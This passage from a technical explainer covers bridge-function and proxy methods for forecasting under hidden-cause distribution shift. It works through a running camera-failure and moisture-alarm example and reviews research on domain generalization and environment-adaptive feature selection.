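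The calculation uses only each depot's failure rate and the share of its frames that had alarms, so it can be done without knowing which failed frames had alarms. It works even if alarms and failures are related within a lens state, as long as that relation is the same at every depot.

*Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result, for estimating the effect of a treatment in a target where only the proxy is observed. Without a treatment, its formula reduces to the depot calculation, which multiplies the source failure rates by the inverse of the matrix of alarm shares, and then by the target's alarm shares. The matrix must have rank at least equal to the number of hidden states, and the paper gives a counterexample in which the answer is not unique because this condition fails.

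A bridge value can be negative because it isn't a probability. The two values are the ends of a straight line:

failure rate = −0.034 + 0.543 × alarm share

A depot's share can only be between 10% and 80%. The minimum is 10% because the alarm sounds on 10% of frames even if every lens is clear. Over this range, the line rises from 2% to 40%. The line's value of −3.4% at a share of zero doesn't apply to any possible depot.

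If we group all the frames with an alarm, the group's alarm share is 100%. The line predicts a failure rate of 50.9% for this group, but the true rate in the target is 34.0%. The prediction is too high because the bridge uses the alarm share to estimate how many lenses have condensation, and selecting frames by their alarms raises the share far more than it raises the prevalence of condensation. A bridge can therefore estimate the failure rate of a depot, or of a region defined by some other feature, but not the failure rate given an alarm.

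The demister could define such a region. On the humid coast described earlier, the alarm sounds on 30.5% of frames with the demister on and 18.9% with it off. The line converts these shares into failure rates of 13.1% and 6.8%, which are both correct, whereas the old demister forecast gave 10.5% and 4.2%. This works because the demister is related to the alarm and to failure only through condensation. If darkness defined the region instead, the engineer would need separate bridge values for dark and light frames, because darkness can make the detector fail even when the lens is clear.

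### Which independences each method needs

Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020), in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, turned bridge functions into a general approach to observational studies. In this approach, analysts treat the recorded covariates as imperfect proxies and sort them by role, instead of adjusting for all of them and hoping that no confounding remains. In one of the paper's examples, doctors used a patient's CD4 cell count to decide when to start HIV treatment. The count is an error-prone snapshot of the immune system, which is what affects the course of the disease, so it can serve as a proxy on the treatment side. A cognitive screening score can serve as a proxy on the outcome side, for the patient's underlying cognitive impairment.

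In the table, W is the outcome-side proxy (the alarm) and Z is the treatment-side proxy (the depot). Every independence holds among cases with the same value of the hidden cause.

| Method | Outside information | Required independences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland (1980), adjusting for one proxy | None | W from treatment and outcome | Usually less bias |
| Greenland and Lash (2008), matrix correction | Proxy link | W from treatment and outcome | Unbiased effect in large samples |
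| Kuroki and Pearl (2014), matrix decomposition | None, but a second proxy | W from Z, treatment and outcome; Z from outcome at each treatment | Proxy link and effect |
| Miao and colleagues, bridge function | None, but a second proxy | W from Z and treatment; Z from outcome at each treatment | Effect without the proxy link |

A failure forecast involves no treatment unless someone intervenes, as with the heater. Without a treatment, the bridge needs only two independence assumptions. Among frames in the same lens state, the depot must be unrelated to the alarm and unrelated to failure. The log doesn't record the lens state, so we can't use it to confirm either assumption. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumptions are also untestable, but consider them easier to judge from subject knowledge than the usual assumption that no confounder is missing. Timing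 can help, since a treatment can't affect a measurement taken before it.

### Predicting individual cases in a new environment

The depot calculation gives one failure rate for the whole target, but a forecaster usually wants a different probability for each case. In *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024) use bridge functions to predict an outcome Y from features X after a latent shift, without any outcomes from the target. They consider two settings.

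In the multi-domain setting, several source environments supply X, the proxy W and Y, and the target supplies X and W. The bridge may now depend on the features. For every source r it must satisfy

E_r[Y | x] = Σ_w m(w, x) × P_r(w | x)

and the prediction for the target replaces P_r(w | x) with the distribution of the proxy there. The two-depot example is the special case without features. If the hidden cause has k values, Tsai and colleagues require at least k source environments and at least k proxy values, and the environments must differ enough for the equations to have a unique solution.

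In the concept bottleneck setting, one source is enough, but both environments must also supply a "concept" C, an intermediate variable that carries the direct relationship between X and Y. In the paper's example, X is a knee X-ray, C is a set of clinical features of the knee, and Y is the severity of osteoporosis. Patients with the same clinical features but different images may differ in the hidden cause, so variation in X can serve the same purpose as the different depots.

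The theorem for this setting assumes a latent shift, a bridge function in each environment, and a proxy independent of X and C given the hidden cause. Y must be independent of X once both the concept and the hidden cause are known. Every value of the hidden cause that occurs in the target must also occur in the source, and X and C must vary enough with it (the completeness condition explained below). Under these assumptions, a bridge fitted in the source is also valid in the target:

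E_target[Y | x] = average of h_source(W, C) over the target's distribution of W and C given x

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues solved a similar problem earlier by reconstructing the hidden groups. Their method estimates how the outcome depends on the features within each group. It then inverts a confusion matrix to find how much more or less common each group is in the target, and reweights the groups to match. The method needs the proxy and the concept only in the source, but the hidden cause must be discrete with a known number of values, and the groups must satisfy further linear independence conditions. Tsai and colleagues drop those requirements in the concept setting but need the proxy and the concept in the target as well.

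In a simulation with a binary hidden cause, Tsai and colleagues raised the cause's prevalence from 10% in the source to as much as 90% in the target. Their method's AUROC stayed nearly constant, while the AUROCs of the other methods, including two versions of the group-reconstruction method, fell. Giving one of those versions the target's proxies didn't improve it. In three multi-domain simulations, the bridge had AUROCs of 0.885, 0.932 and 0.857, compared with 0.803, 0.894 and 0.848 for training on the combined sources and 0.943, 0.943 and 0.888 for training on labeled target data. The bridge's gain over training on the combined sources therefore ranged from 0.009 to 0.082.

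Results on real chest X-rays were mixed. The task was to predict whether a radiologist had reported no abnormality. The researchers resampled the images to change how patients' sex was related to the label, and used age as the proxy because they expected it to be related to the presence of abnormalities. Adaptation with concepts recovered much of the lost performance, but this was a favorable test because the concept was a numerical summary of the radiologist's report, and the label came from the same report. Multi-domain adaptation barely beat a model trained on the combined sources and did no better than similar methods that ignored the target. The two sources had prevalences of 10% and 20%, and the researchers suggest that the domains may have been too few or too similar for the amount of noise.

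Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, use only one source and a discrete proxy, with no proxies from the target. They train a network to estimate the hidden state from X, with a separate predictor for each state, and then reweight the predictors for the target. Their method requires that each hidden state have probability at least η for some input, where η is above one half. Their bound on the error in recovering the hidden states is proportional to (1 − η)/(2η − 1), so it shrinks to zero as η approaches 1 and grows without limit as η approaches one half. They argue that η approaches 1 as informative features accumulate. This is plausible when the cause is visible but unlabeled, as in an image, but much less so when the cause is absent from the record. At depot A, for instance, even an alarm raises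 the probability of condensation only to 47%, which is below one half.

### Completeness

Bridge methods need the observed variables to reflect every relevant change in the hidden cause. Suppose both depots had condensation on 10% of frames. The two equations for the bridge would then be identical, and any line through an alarm share of 17% and a failure rate of 5.8% would fit the log equally well. That includes a flat line, which would predict a failure rate of 5.8% for the target, and the correct line, which would predict 17.2%.

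For the depots, completeness means that if a function g(U) of the hidden cause averages to zero in every source environment, then g must be zero everywhere. Otherwise, adding g to the failure mechanism could change the target's failure rate without changing any source failure rate. With two lens states and two depots, completeness holds if condensation is more common at one depot than at the other.

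Miao and colleagues pair this with a second completeness condition, which requires the outcome-side proxy to vary enough with the hidden cause. For discrete variables, the two conditions together amount to requiring that a matrix of observed probabilities, such as the alarm shares S, be invertible. An engineer can check whether S is invertible but can't establish from the log that the lens has only two relevant states. If it has three, a binary alarm can't satisfy the second condition, even if S is invertible.

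A bridge may still exist by luck. Suppose light mist triggers the alarm on 45% of frames and makes the detector fail on 21%. The point (45%, 21%) lies on the line through the points for clear lenses (10%, 2%) and heavy condensation (80%, 40%), so the original bridge works for any mixture of the three states. If light mist instead made the detector fail on only 5% of frames, no pair of bridge values would fit all three.

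A continuous hidden cause, such as the amount of water on the lens, is harder still. Tsai and colleagues construct a counterexample for the multi-domain setting, where the hidden cause is an angle u whose density in source r is proportional to 1 + cos(ru). If there are k sources and a candidate bridge differs from the true outcome rate by cos((k + 1)u), the difference averages to zero in every source, so the candidate fits them all perfectly. But if the target has density proportional to 1 + cos((k + 1)u), the average error there is one half. For failure rates, if the same error were scaled to range from −20 to +20 percentage points, the forecast for the target would be wrong by 10 points, however many sources the forecaster had used.

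This example requires the error to oscillate faster as k grows. If the failure rate changes smoothly with the hidden cause, Tsai and colleagues expect additional sources to reduce the error, but they leave the rate of improvement to future work. If completeness does not hold, the data may still bound the failure rate.

### States that the proxy cannot distinguish

Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, try to avoid assuming completeness. They group all values of the hidden cause that produce the same distribution of proxy readings, and call each group a latent equivalent class. For example, an expert who inspects drones might give the same rating to several manufacturers of different quality. The rating can't distinguish these manufacturers from one another, but it may still distinguish good manufacturers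 from bad ones overall.

The rank condition applies to a matrix of each class's share of each source environment, with a row for each environment and a column for each class. The matrix's rank must equal the number of classes, so there must be at least as many environments as classes. This condition is weaker than completeness because the data don't have to distinguish states within a class.

Another necessary assumption, called compatibility, is that a single set of failure rates, one per class, accounts for the failure rates in all the source environments. This may not hold, because the states within a class may have different failure rates, so the class average depends on how common each state is.

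Suppose the detector fails on 30% of frames when there is a film of dust on the lens. The alarm sounds on 10% of frames whether the lens is dusty or clear, so dusty and clear lenses belong to the same class. If 5% of the frames without condensation are dusty at both depots, the class fails on 3.4% of frames, and the depots' overall failure rates are 7.1% and 14.4%. A bridge fitted to these rates predicts a failure rate of 18.0% for a target with condensation on 40% of frames. This prediction is correct if dust is as common among the target's frames without condensation as it is at the depots, even though the alarm can't detect dust.

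If the target is a dry region where half of the remaining frames are dusty, the true failure rate is 25.6%, but the alarm share is still 38%, so the predicted rate is still 18.0%.

The depots satisfy both the rank condition and compatibility. With two depots and two classes, compatibility follows from the rank condition, because a line can always pass through two points. Rahiminasab and colleagues assume compatibility only for the source environments. They prove that every bridge that fits the sources gives the same prediction for the target, but the dust example shows that this shared prediction can be wrong. It is guaranteed to be correct only if the failure rate within each class is also the same in the target. They list as a failure case a proxy that misses all the variation that matters to the outcome, and they say compatibility isn't directly testable. A third depot could help test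 it. If half of its frames without condensation were dusty, its failure rate would lie well above the line through the other two.

Their learning method also chooses which samples to send to an expert for proxy readings, favoring environments where the proxy's distribution is most uncertain. They compared it with the method of Tsai and colleagues on five datasets with simulated hidden causes, proxies and outcomes, two of them built on real records. At the largest shift, their method had a mean squared error of 0.40 on one fully simulated dataset, against 1.09 for the older method and 0.20 for a version with access to all the target data. On a dataset built on US census records, the corresponding errors were 0.132, 0.150 and 0.128. At the smallest shift, a simpler method did slightly better on three of the five datasets.

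These experiments don't confirm the theorem. They used two source environments, but one proxy had four classes and the others had infinitely many, so the rank condition could not hold. The method also received outcomes for two of every five samples it queried, and used labeled target samples to adjust the bridge. A few target outcomes may therefore account for much of the method's success.

### Weak proxies

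Like the formula for a known link, a bridge fitted to data is sensitive to small errors when the proxy responds weakly to the cause. If the alarm sounds in only 15% of condensation cases, the alarm shares at depots A and B are 10.5% and 11.5%, so the slope of the line depends on a difference of one percentage point. Underestimating depot B's share by half a point changes the prediction for the target from 17.2% to 28.6%. With the original alarm, the same mistake changes it only to 17.6%.

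*Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of a pair of proxies by the smallest singular value of a matrix that relates them. A value near zero means that very different bridges fit the data almost equally well. For the matrix of depot alarm shares, this value is 0.124 with the original alarm and 0.008 with the weak one. A common remedy is to penalize large bridge values, which stabilizes the estimate but biases it.

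Wang and colleagues analyze estimators that combine two bridges, one for the outcome and one for the treatment. Weak proxies magnify the errors in both. The usual bound on the bias multiplies the two errors, which counts the magnification twice, but Wang and colleagues prove that it enters the bias only once. In their numerical example, the usual bound overstated the bias by a factor of about 50. Their confidence bands for treatment effects contained the truth in 99.8% to 100% of simulations, so they are somewhat wider than necessary. A standard method's bands contained it in 68.4% to 89.2%, well short of the method's 95% target.

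*PROXIMALFM* (Muller, Kharel and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on simulated datasets with hidden confounders so that it can estimate treatment effects directly from a table of data, without solving for a bridge in each new dataset. The network's advantage was clearest when confounding was strong and the proxies were weak. In easier conditions, methods that adjusted for the proxies and assumed no further confounding did surprisingly well. The network's uncertainty estimates were reliable on data like its training data but overconfident on datasets built from real covariates, and the overconfidence grew with the amount of data.

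In another test, on a physical system with known causal relationships, methods that ignored the proximal assumptions outperformed the proximal ones, including the new network. The test covered only 12 configurations of one simple system, with 1,000 observations each, but it is a reason to compare a bridge estimate with a simpler one before relying on it.

### Invalid proxies

A strong proxy can still violate the independence assumptions. Suppose depot B has older detectors that fail three percentage points more often in every lens state. Its failure rate is then 16.4% instead of 13.4%, and the bridge attributes the whole difference between the depots to condensation. For a target with the newer detectors, it predicts 21.7% instead of 17.2%. This error can't be detected with only two depots, because a line fits any two points exactly.

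Rakshit, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2023), in *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies*, warn that a single invalid proxy can severely bias the usual methods. They show how to use agreement among many candidate proxies in a linear model. Candidates are valid if they are related to the outcome only through the hidden cause, and all valid candidates have the same ratio of association with the outcome to association with the other proxy. Similarly, the difference in failure rate between two depots, divided by the difference in alarm share, is 0.543 for any two valid depots, but 0.757 for depot A and the depot with older detectors.

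Agreement alone can't show which candidates are valid. In one of the paper's examples, two candidates have a ratio of 1 and two have a ratio of 2, so either pair could be the valid one. The method needs an upper limit on the number of invalid candidates that is low enough to rule out all but one ratio. It selects candidates with the LASSO, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero. An extension also allows for invalid proxies on the outcome side.

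*Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (Yu, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) describes a method that assumes at least γ of the K treatment-side proxies are valid and constructs a bridge that works whichever ones they are, so the analyst doesn't have to identify the invalid ones. The valid proxies don't have to be a majority, but the outcome-side proxy must be valid. The analyst can repeat the calculation with different values of γ. The estimated effect should stay the same, apart from sampling error, as long as γ doesn't exceed the true number of valid proxies, so a large change suggests that some of those values are too high.

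## Keeping or dropping a proxy in a new environment

The bridge methods assume that the moisture alarm responds to condensation in the target environment as it did in the source. A forecaster who doubts this might drop the alarm and use only features whose relation to failure should stay the same in a new environment. Researchers in domain generalization, who train models in some environments (or "domains") and test them in others, disagree about whether dropping features like the alarm is worthwhile.

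### The argument for causal features

The case for using only the direct causes of an outcome has four premises:

1. The direct causes produce the outcome in the same way in every environment.
2. Environments differ only through interventions on other variables, which may be very strong.
3. The recorded features include all the direct causes.
4. The forecaster wants the smallest possible error in the worst environment.

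The first three premises imply that P(Y | direct causes) is the same in every environment, so a forecast based on those causes stays valid in all of them. The fourth premise excludes all other features. Premise 2 allows environments that scramble an alarm, and a forecast that gives the alarm any weight can do very badly there.

A hidden cause violates the third premise, so a forecast from the recorded causes depends on how common the hidden cause is, just as the alarm forecast does. Suppose the camera's log also records darkness, which adds five percentage points to the failure rate in either lens state and is unrelated to condensation. In the source, 5.8% of light frames and 10.8% of dark frames fail. When condensation rises to 40% of frames, the rates are 17.2% and 22.2%. The effect of darkness hasn't changed, but a forecast from darkness alone is now 11.4 points too low. A forecast that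 also uses the alarm is 7.8 points too low on average.

Invariant prediction is a similar strategy for people who don't know the causes. It keeps a set of features only if its relation to the outcome was the same in all the source environments. If a hidden cause varied among those environments, there may be no such set.

The fourth premise is a choice about what to protect against. Even if every cause is recorded, the predictor with the best worst-case performance can be less accurate than other predictors in every environment that actually occurs.

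### Sixteen prediction tasks

Experiments have mostly not supported the cautious strategy. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared algorithms on seven multi-domain datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on the pooled data, matched the best specialized methods.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt compared sets of features grouped by their likely causal relation to the outcome. They used 16 tabular classification tasks, such as predicting income, unemployment, voting and hospital readmission. For diabetes, where the domains were racial groups, they classed sex, education, marital status and former smoking as causal. A broader "arguably causal" set added features such as obesity and diet, which diabetes may also influence. They classed high blood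 pressure and heart disease as anti-causal, meaning effects of diabetes.

Models with all the features had the best accuracy, within error bars, in both the original and the new domains in all 16 tasks. In seven tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less in the new domain with all the features than with only the causal ones. The causal features led to a smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the most common label for everyone.

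The causal models were weak partly because they used so few features. For hospital mortality, the causal set had 5 of the 7,491 features, while the arguably causal set had 1,445. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the arguably causal set lost about as much accuracy in new domains as the full set did.

Five tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features did no better than a constant guess in the original domains and extremely badly in new domains in two of the tasks. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five. A feature that predicts poorly by itself can therefore still improve predictions when combined with others.

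The main exception was the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Some subsets of the features beat the full set in the new domain, and all of those subsets left out the skill that the question tested. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so the exception doesn't support the case for causal features.

Nastl and Hardt say their results don't contradict the theory, because they think such data rarely meet its assumptions. They also suggest that using every feature might work because, if the domains only reweight the same cases, the best classifier for one domain is the best for all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features. But a latent shift reweights cases by a variable outside the features, so the best classifier can change.

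Accuracy is also a coarse measure of failure forecasts. The alarm forecasts of 19.9% and 2.9% are both below one half, so a classifier would predict "no failure" for every frame. Its accuracy would be 94.2% with or without the alarm, even though the alarm makes the probabilities much more informative.

### Hidden causes as an explanation

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full feature sets. Many of the features labeled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had the least stable relation to the outcome. Many non-causal features hardly changed, so it makes sense that including them helped. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or there were unmeasured confounders.

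Reddy and colleagues argue that prediction models should account for hidden confounding. In one of their simulations, a hidden variable affects both X and the outcome, and its average differs between environments. The outcome rises with X within each environment but falls as X rises in the pooled data (Simpson's paradox), so a regression on X alone gave the wrong direction. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment recovered the right direction, and adding a proxy for the hidden variable improved predictions in new environments. In another simulation, error fell as they added more proxies.

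The evidence from real data is weaker. Reddy and colleagues used eight of Nastl and Hardt's datasets to estimate the mutual information between the environment E and the features or outcome, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. They found changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) in every dataset and took this as a sign of hidden confounding. But P(Y | X) would also change if the causes produced the outcome differently in each environment, as when US states have different eligibility rules for food stamps. Reddy and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o for possible hidden confounders, such as state economic policies.

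Some of their estimates are also impossible. For seven datasets they put I(Y; E | X), the change in P(Y | X), between 1.9 and 2.1, but a yes-or-no outcome can't carry more than one bit of information. Mutual information obeys the identity

I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E)

Putting their other three estimates into this identity gives values between 0.02 and 0.42 for the eight datasets. The relation between features and outcome seems to differ between environments, but by much less than the published figures imply.

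Reddy and colleagues also give a theorem that favors learning a separate relationship for each environment over learning a single invariant one. When the features cause the outcome, the theorem assumes that knowing the outcome never reduces what the features reveal about the environment. This assumption can fail when the features and the outcome both track the hidden cause almost perfectly, because the features then reveal almost nothing more about the environment once the outcome is known. But in the eight datasets, knowing the outcome changed the estimate by at most about 0.05, so the theorem's formula may be a reasonable approximation there.

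Their comparison of feature sets supports a more qualified conclusion than Nastl and Hardt's. The table shows average percentage accuracy in new environments. XGBoost combines many decision trees, and the multilayer perceptron is a simple neural network. The other three methods are designed to cope with changes in environment.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
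|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Adding the arguably causal features improved every method's accuracy, by 1.8 to 6.9 points. Adding the remaining features changed accuracy by −1.2 to +1.9 points, and three of the five methods got slightly worse. These averages come from five random settings of each method rather than carefully tuned models. They support using more than the few features that are certainly causes, but not adding all the remaining features regardless of the method.

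XGBoost did best with every feature set. A possible reason, given by Reddy (2026) in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, is that boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, implicitly identifies suitable environments in the data when there is hidden confounding.

### Benchmarks that leave the proxies intact

Using every feature may look safe only because the benchmarks are too easy. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the leading benchmarks contain no shift that would make a model perform worse because it relies on spurious features. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the original environment are generally more accurate in the new one too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance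 on spurious features, and show that the pattern disappears under these conditions.

According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, 2024), such a shift must either reverse the spurious correlation or make it much noisier. For the pneumothorax classifier, a suitable test would be a set of X-rays in which the patients with a collapsed lung have no chest drain. X-rays from a second hospital that treats its patients the same way would not be suitable, even if its scanners were very different.

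Average accuracy on a test set can also hide failures caused by a proxy. A follow-up by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for coherent subsets in which the pattern reverses, so that models that were more accurate in the original environment were less accurate in the new one. These subsets sometimes made up more than half of the test set.

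Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes the original audit as covering image datasets from two benchmark collections and a dataset of two million online comments. The audit therefore doesn't show directly that Nastl and Hardt's tabular datasets have the same weakness. The plots that Machlanski and colleagues examined are better evidence, at least for three of the tasks, because many of the non-causal features in those tasks had almost the same relation to the outcome in every domain.

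Machlanski and colleagues also simulated what happens when that relation does change. The outcome depended on one causal feature and several non-causal ones, and the non-causal coefficients either stayed the same in the new environment or changed sign. The model with all the features predicted better than the model with only the causal feature when the coefficients stayed the same, and worse when they changed sign. If the features are independent and the non-causal coefficients are s times their original values in the new environment, ignoring those features adds an error proportional to s², and using the old coefficients adds one proportional to (s − 1)². The old coefficients are better as long as s is above one half, so a proxy can lose almost half of its original effect and still be worth keeping.

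### When a noisy proxy hurts

If the answer depends on the shift, a forecaster needs some way to tell which shift has occurred. Zuo and Wang work this out for a model with one hidden cause, C1, one recorded cause, C2, and a proxy, X:

Y = C1 + C2 + noise

X = C1 − C2 + noise

In the source, C1, C2 and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. For the camera, Y could be how far the detector misplaces an object, C1 the amount of water on the lens, and C2 the image sensor's temperature, since hot sensors produce noisier pictures. X could be a moisture reading that rises with water and falls with heat. All four are in standardized units.

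Without X, the best forecast of Y is C2. This forecast leaves out C1 and the noise in Y, so its mean squared error is E[C1²] + 1.

X alone mixes water and heat, but X + C2 equals C1 plus the noise in X. Least squares gives this sum a weight b:

forecast = C2 + b(X + C2)

b = Var(C1) / (Var(C1) + variance of the noise in X) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

The forecast's error is (1 − b)C1, plus the noise in Y, minus b times the noise in X. If that last noise has variance q in the target, then

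mean squared error = (1 − b)² × E[C1²] + b² × q + 1

Comparing the two errors, the forecaster should drop X when

q > E[C1²] × (2 − b) / b

With b = 0.5 and no change in C1, the threshold is 3, so the noise in X must more than triple before the proxy does more harm than good. If the mean of C1 also moves by 2, then E[C1²] is 5 and the threshold rises to 15, because there is more for the proxy to detect.

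| Environment | Error without X | Error with X |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean of C1 rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Extra variance of 4 on C2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Extra variance of 4 on X | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Only the noise added to X makes dropping it better than keeping it at its original weight. Even then, reducing the weight would be better than dropping X. With a noise variance of 5, reducing b from 0.5 to 1/6 would cut the error to 1.83, compared with 2.0 without X.

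The threshold also depends on the data used to fit b. If some source environments had noisy moisture readings and the average noise variance was 3, least squares would give b = 0.25, and X would be worth keeping until its noise variance in the new environment reached 7. Fitting the forecast to varied environments gives the proxy a smaller weight, so noise in the proxy adds less error.

The forecaster can't observe q but can observe the variances of X and C2. The difference between them is Var(C1) + q, which is 2 in the source. If the mean and variance of C1 haven't changed, the forecaster should drop X when this difference exceeds 4, and doesn't need any outcomes from the target to apply this rule.

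### A selector that reads the inputs

Outside a toy model nobody has such a formula, so Zuo and Wang estimate the rule from past environments. Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection, works as follows:

1. Collect data with known outcomes from many source environments, and list the subsets of features worth considering.
2. For each subset, fit one predictor to the pooled data and leave it fixed.
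3. Summarize the features in each environment, for example by their standard deviations and correlations, without using the outcomes.
4. Measure each predictor's error in each environment.
5. Train a selector that takes an environment's summary and assigns weights to the predictors, so as to minimize the average of their weighted errors.
6. In the target, compute the same summary from a batch of unlabeled cases. Then use the predictor with the largest weight, or a weighted average of them all.

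The fifth step uses all the errors, not just which predictor did best, so the selector loses little by confusing two predictors that are almost equally good. The method doesn't require knowing which features are causes. An analyst who knows them can require every subset to include them, but this can make predictions worse if a cause is correlated with a hidden cause.

With many features there are too many subsets to list, so a second version of the method trains a neural network to give each feature a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the environment. A single shared predictor uses the weighted features.

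The guarantee covers the version with listed subsets. It assumes that the target is a random draw from the same population of environments as the sources, and that errors are bounded. With high probability, the learned selector's expected error in a new environment is then close to that of the best available selector. The gap shrinks as the number of environments and the number of cases in each one grow, provided the selector isn't too flexible. But even the best available selector may be poor if the summary omits relevant information. The guarantee also holds only on average over that population, so it doesn't protect against kinds of shift that the population lacks.

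In simulations of the toy model, the test environments shifted the mean of C1 or added noise to C2 or X. The selector had an average error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always keeping X and 3.38 for never using it. Most of the reduction in error therefore came from using X at all. When none of the training environments had a disturbance, the selector couldn't learn when to drop X and did no better than always keeping it. It did worse than always keeping X when outcomes were very noisy and there were few environments, with an error of 2.80 against 2.49.

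### Bike rentals and incomes

Zuo and Wang compared the selector with a contextual predictor, which lets every coefficient vary with the environment's summary. In principle this is better, because it can reduce a noisy proxy's weight instead of choosing between fixed predictors. In the basic simulation, the contextual predictor's error was 1.81 and the selector's was 2.11. But the contextual predictor has more to estimate, and it must extrapolate when the target is unlike anything in the sources. With eight irrelevant features added, its error was 3.02 and the selector's was 2.15.

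The first real dataset has 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. The task was to predict a transformed count of rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, with each day as an environment. None of the models used the hour of the day, which presumably affects rentals a great deal and which temperature partly reflects.

| Method | Mean squared error, bike rentals |
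|---|---|
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 |
| Selector | 33.78 |
| Least squares on all four features | 35.08 |
| Invariant prediction | 47.44 |

Invariant prediction did so badly because it found no set of features with a stable relation to rentals and therefore predicted the same number for every hour. The selector's error was 3.7% below that of least squares, and the contextual predictor's was 13.4% below. The contextual predictor had little to learn and little need to extrapolate, because there were only four features and the training days came from both years. The version of the selector that performed best in tuning always averaged the predictors, so its gain came from averaging rather than from clear decisions to keep or drop a feature.

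The second dataset has about 1.66 million US census records, with 51 environments (the states and Puerto Rico). The task was to predict the logarithm of a person's income from features such as age, education and occupation. The neural-network version of the method had an error of 0.6140, compared with 0.6165 for least squares and 0.6134 for the contextual predictor. These differences are much smaller than the standard deviation between groups of held-out states, which was about 0.02.

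Both adaptive methods had learned their own summaries of each state. When Zuo and Wang replaced these with a fixed list of averages, standard deviations and category shares, the selector's error rose only to 0.6152, but the contextual predictor's rose to 1.1792. Most of the increase came from Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states. The contextual predictor's error there was 24.11, so it typically missed incomes by a factor of more than 100. In the same state, the error was 0.89 for the selector and 0.78 for least squares. The selector can't fail so badly because it only chooses or averages predictors fitted to the pooled data, or shrinks their coefficients.

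### Two shifts with identical inputs

The rule for dropping X relied on the variance of C1 staying the same. Suppose the moisture readings have become more variable and the engineer doesn't know why. The amount of water on the lens may now vary more, which would add 4 to the variance of C1, or the moisture sensor may have become noisier, which would add 4 to the variance of X.

In both cases, C2 has variance 1, X has variance 7, their covariance is −1 and their means are zero. The variables are normally distributed, so these numbers determine the whole distribution of the inputs. No amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the two cases, but they call for opposite decisions:

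| Cause of the extra variance | Error without X | Error with X | Effect of keeping X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water on the lens (C1) | 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 lower |
| Sensor noise (X) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 higher |

Any rule that uses only unlabeled inputs must make the same choice in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Zuo and Wang point out that the contextual predictor has the same limitation. The ideal weight on X + C2 is 5/6 if the water varies more and 1/6 if the sensor is noisier, and each gives an error of 1.83 in its own case, but a predictor that can't distinguish the cases must use one weight for both.

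Changes in the mean cause the same difficulty. If the average moisture reading rises by 2, the lenses may be wetter or the sensor may have drifted. Similarly, when the share of frames that set off the moisture alarm rose from 17% to 38%, the bridge's predicted failure rate of 17.2% rested on the assumption that condensation caused the rise. But the share would also reach 38% if condensation had stayed at 10% and the alarm had begun to sound on a third of clear lenses. The failure rate would then still be 5.8%.

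Zuo and Wang give a general condition for linear models in which environments shift means or add noise. The means and covariances of the inputs are enough to choose the best subset if any two interventions that change the inputs in the same way also change the outcome in the same way. An intervention on a recorded feature changes that feature directly, so the condition can fail only because of a hidden cause, which shows up only through its proxies. In simulations with two shifts that changed the inputs in the same way but the outcome differently, the selector's error was between the error from always keeping X and the error from always dropping it.

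An engineer with no further information can still compare the two choices. Keeping X is better than dropping it by 3.5 if the water varies more, and worse by 0.5 if the sensor is noisier. Dropping X is therefore better on average only if a noisier sensor is more than seven times as likely as more variable water.

Knowing what could have changed may be enough to tell which explanation is right. If a maintenance record shows that the fleet fitted a cheaper moisture sensor that month, sensor noise is the more likely explanation. A bench test with a known amount of water would measure the noise directly.

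A second proxy can also help if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the vehicle also has an optical sensor whose reading equals C1 plus its own noise. The covariance between that reading and X + C2 equals the variance of C1, so it rises from 1 to 5 if the water varies more and stays at 1 if the moisture sensor is noisier. The optical sensor would not help if both sensors shared a faulty power supply, because that could make their errors correlated.

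Measuring the errors on about 30 independent frames from the target would also usually show whether the water varies more or the moisture sensor is noisier, because the correlation between X and Y is 0.57 in the first case and zero in the second.

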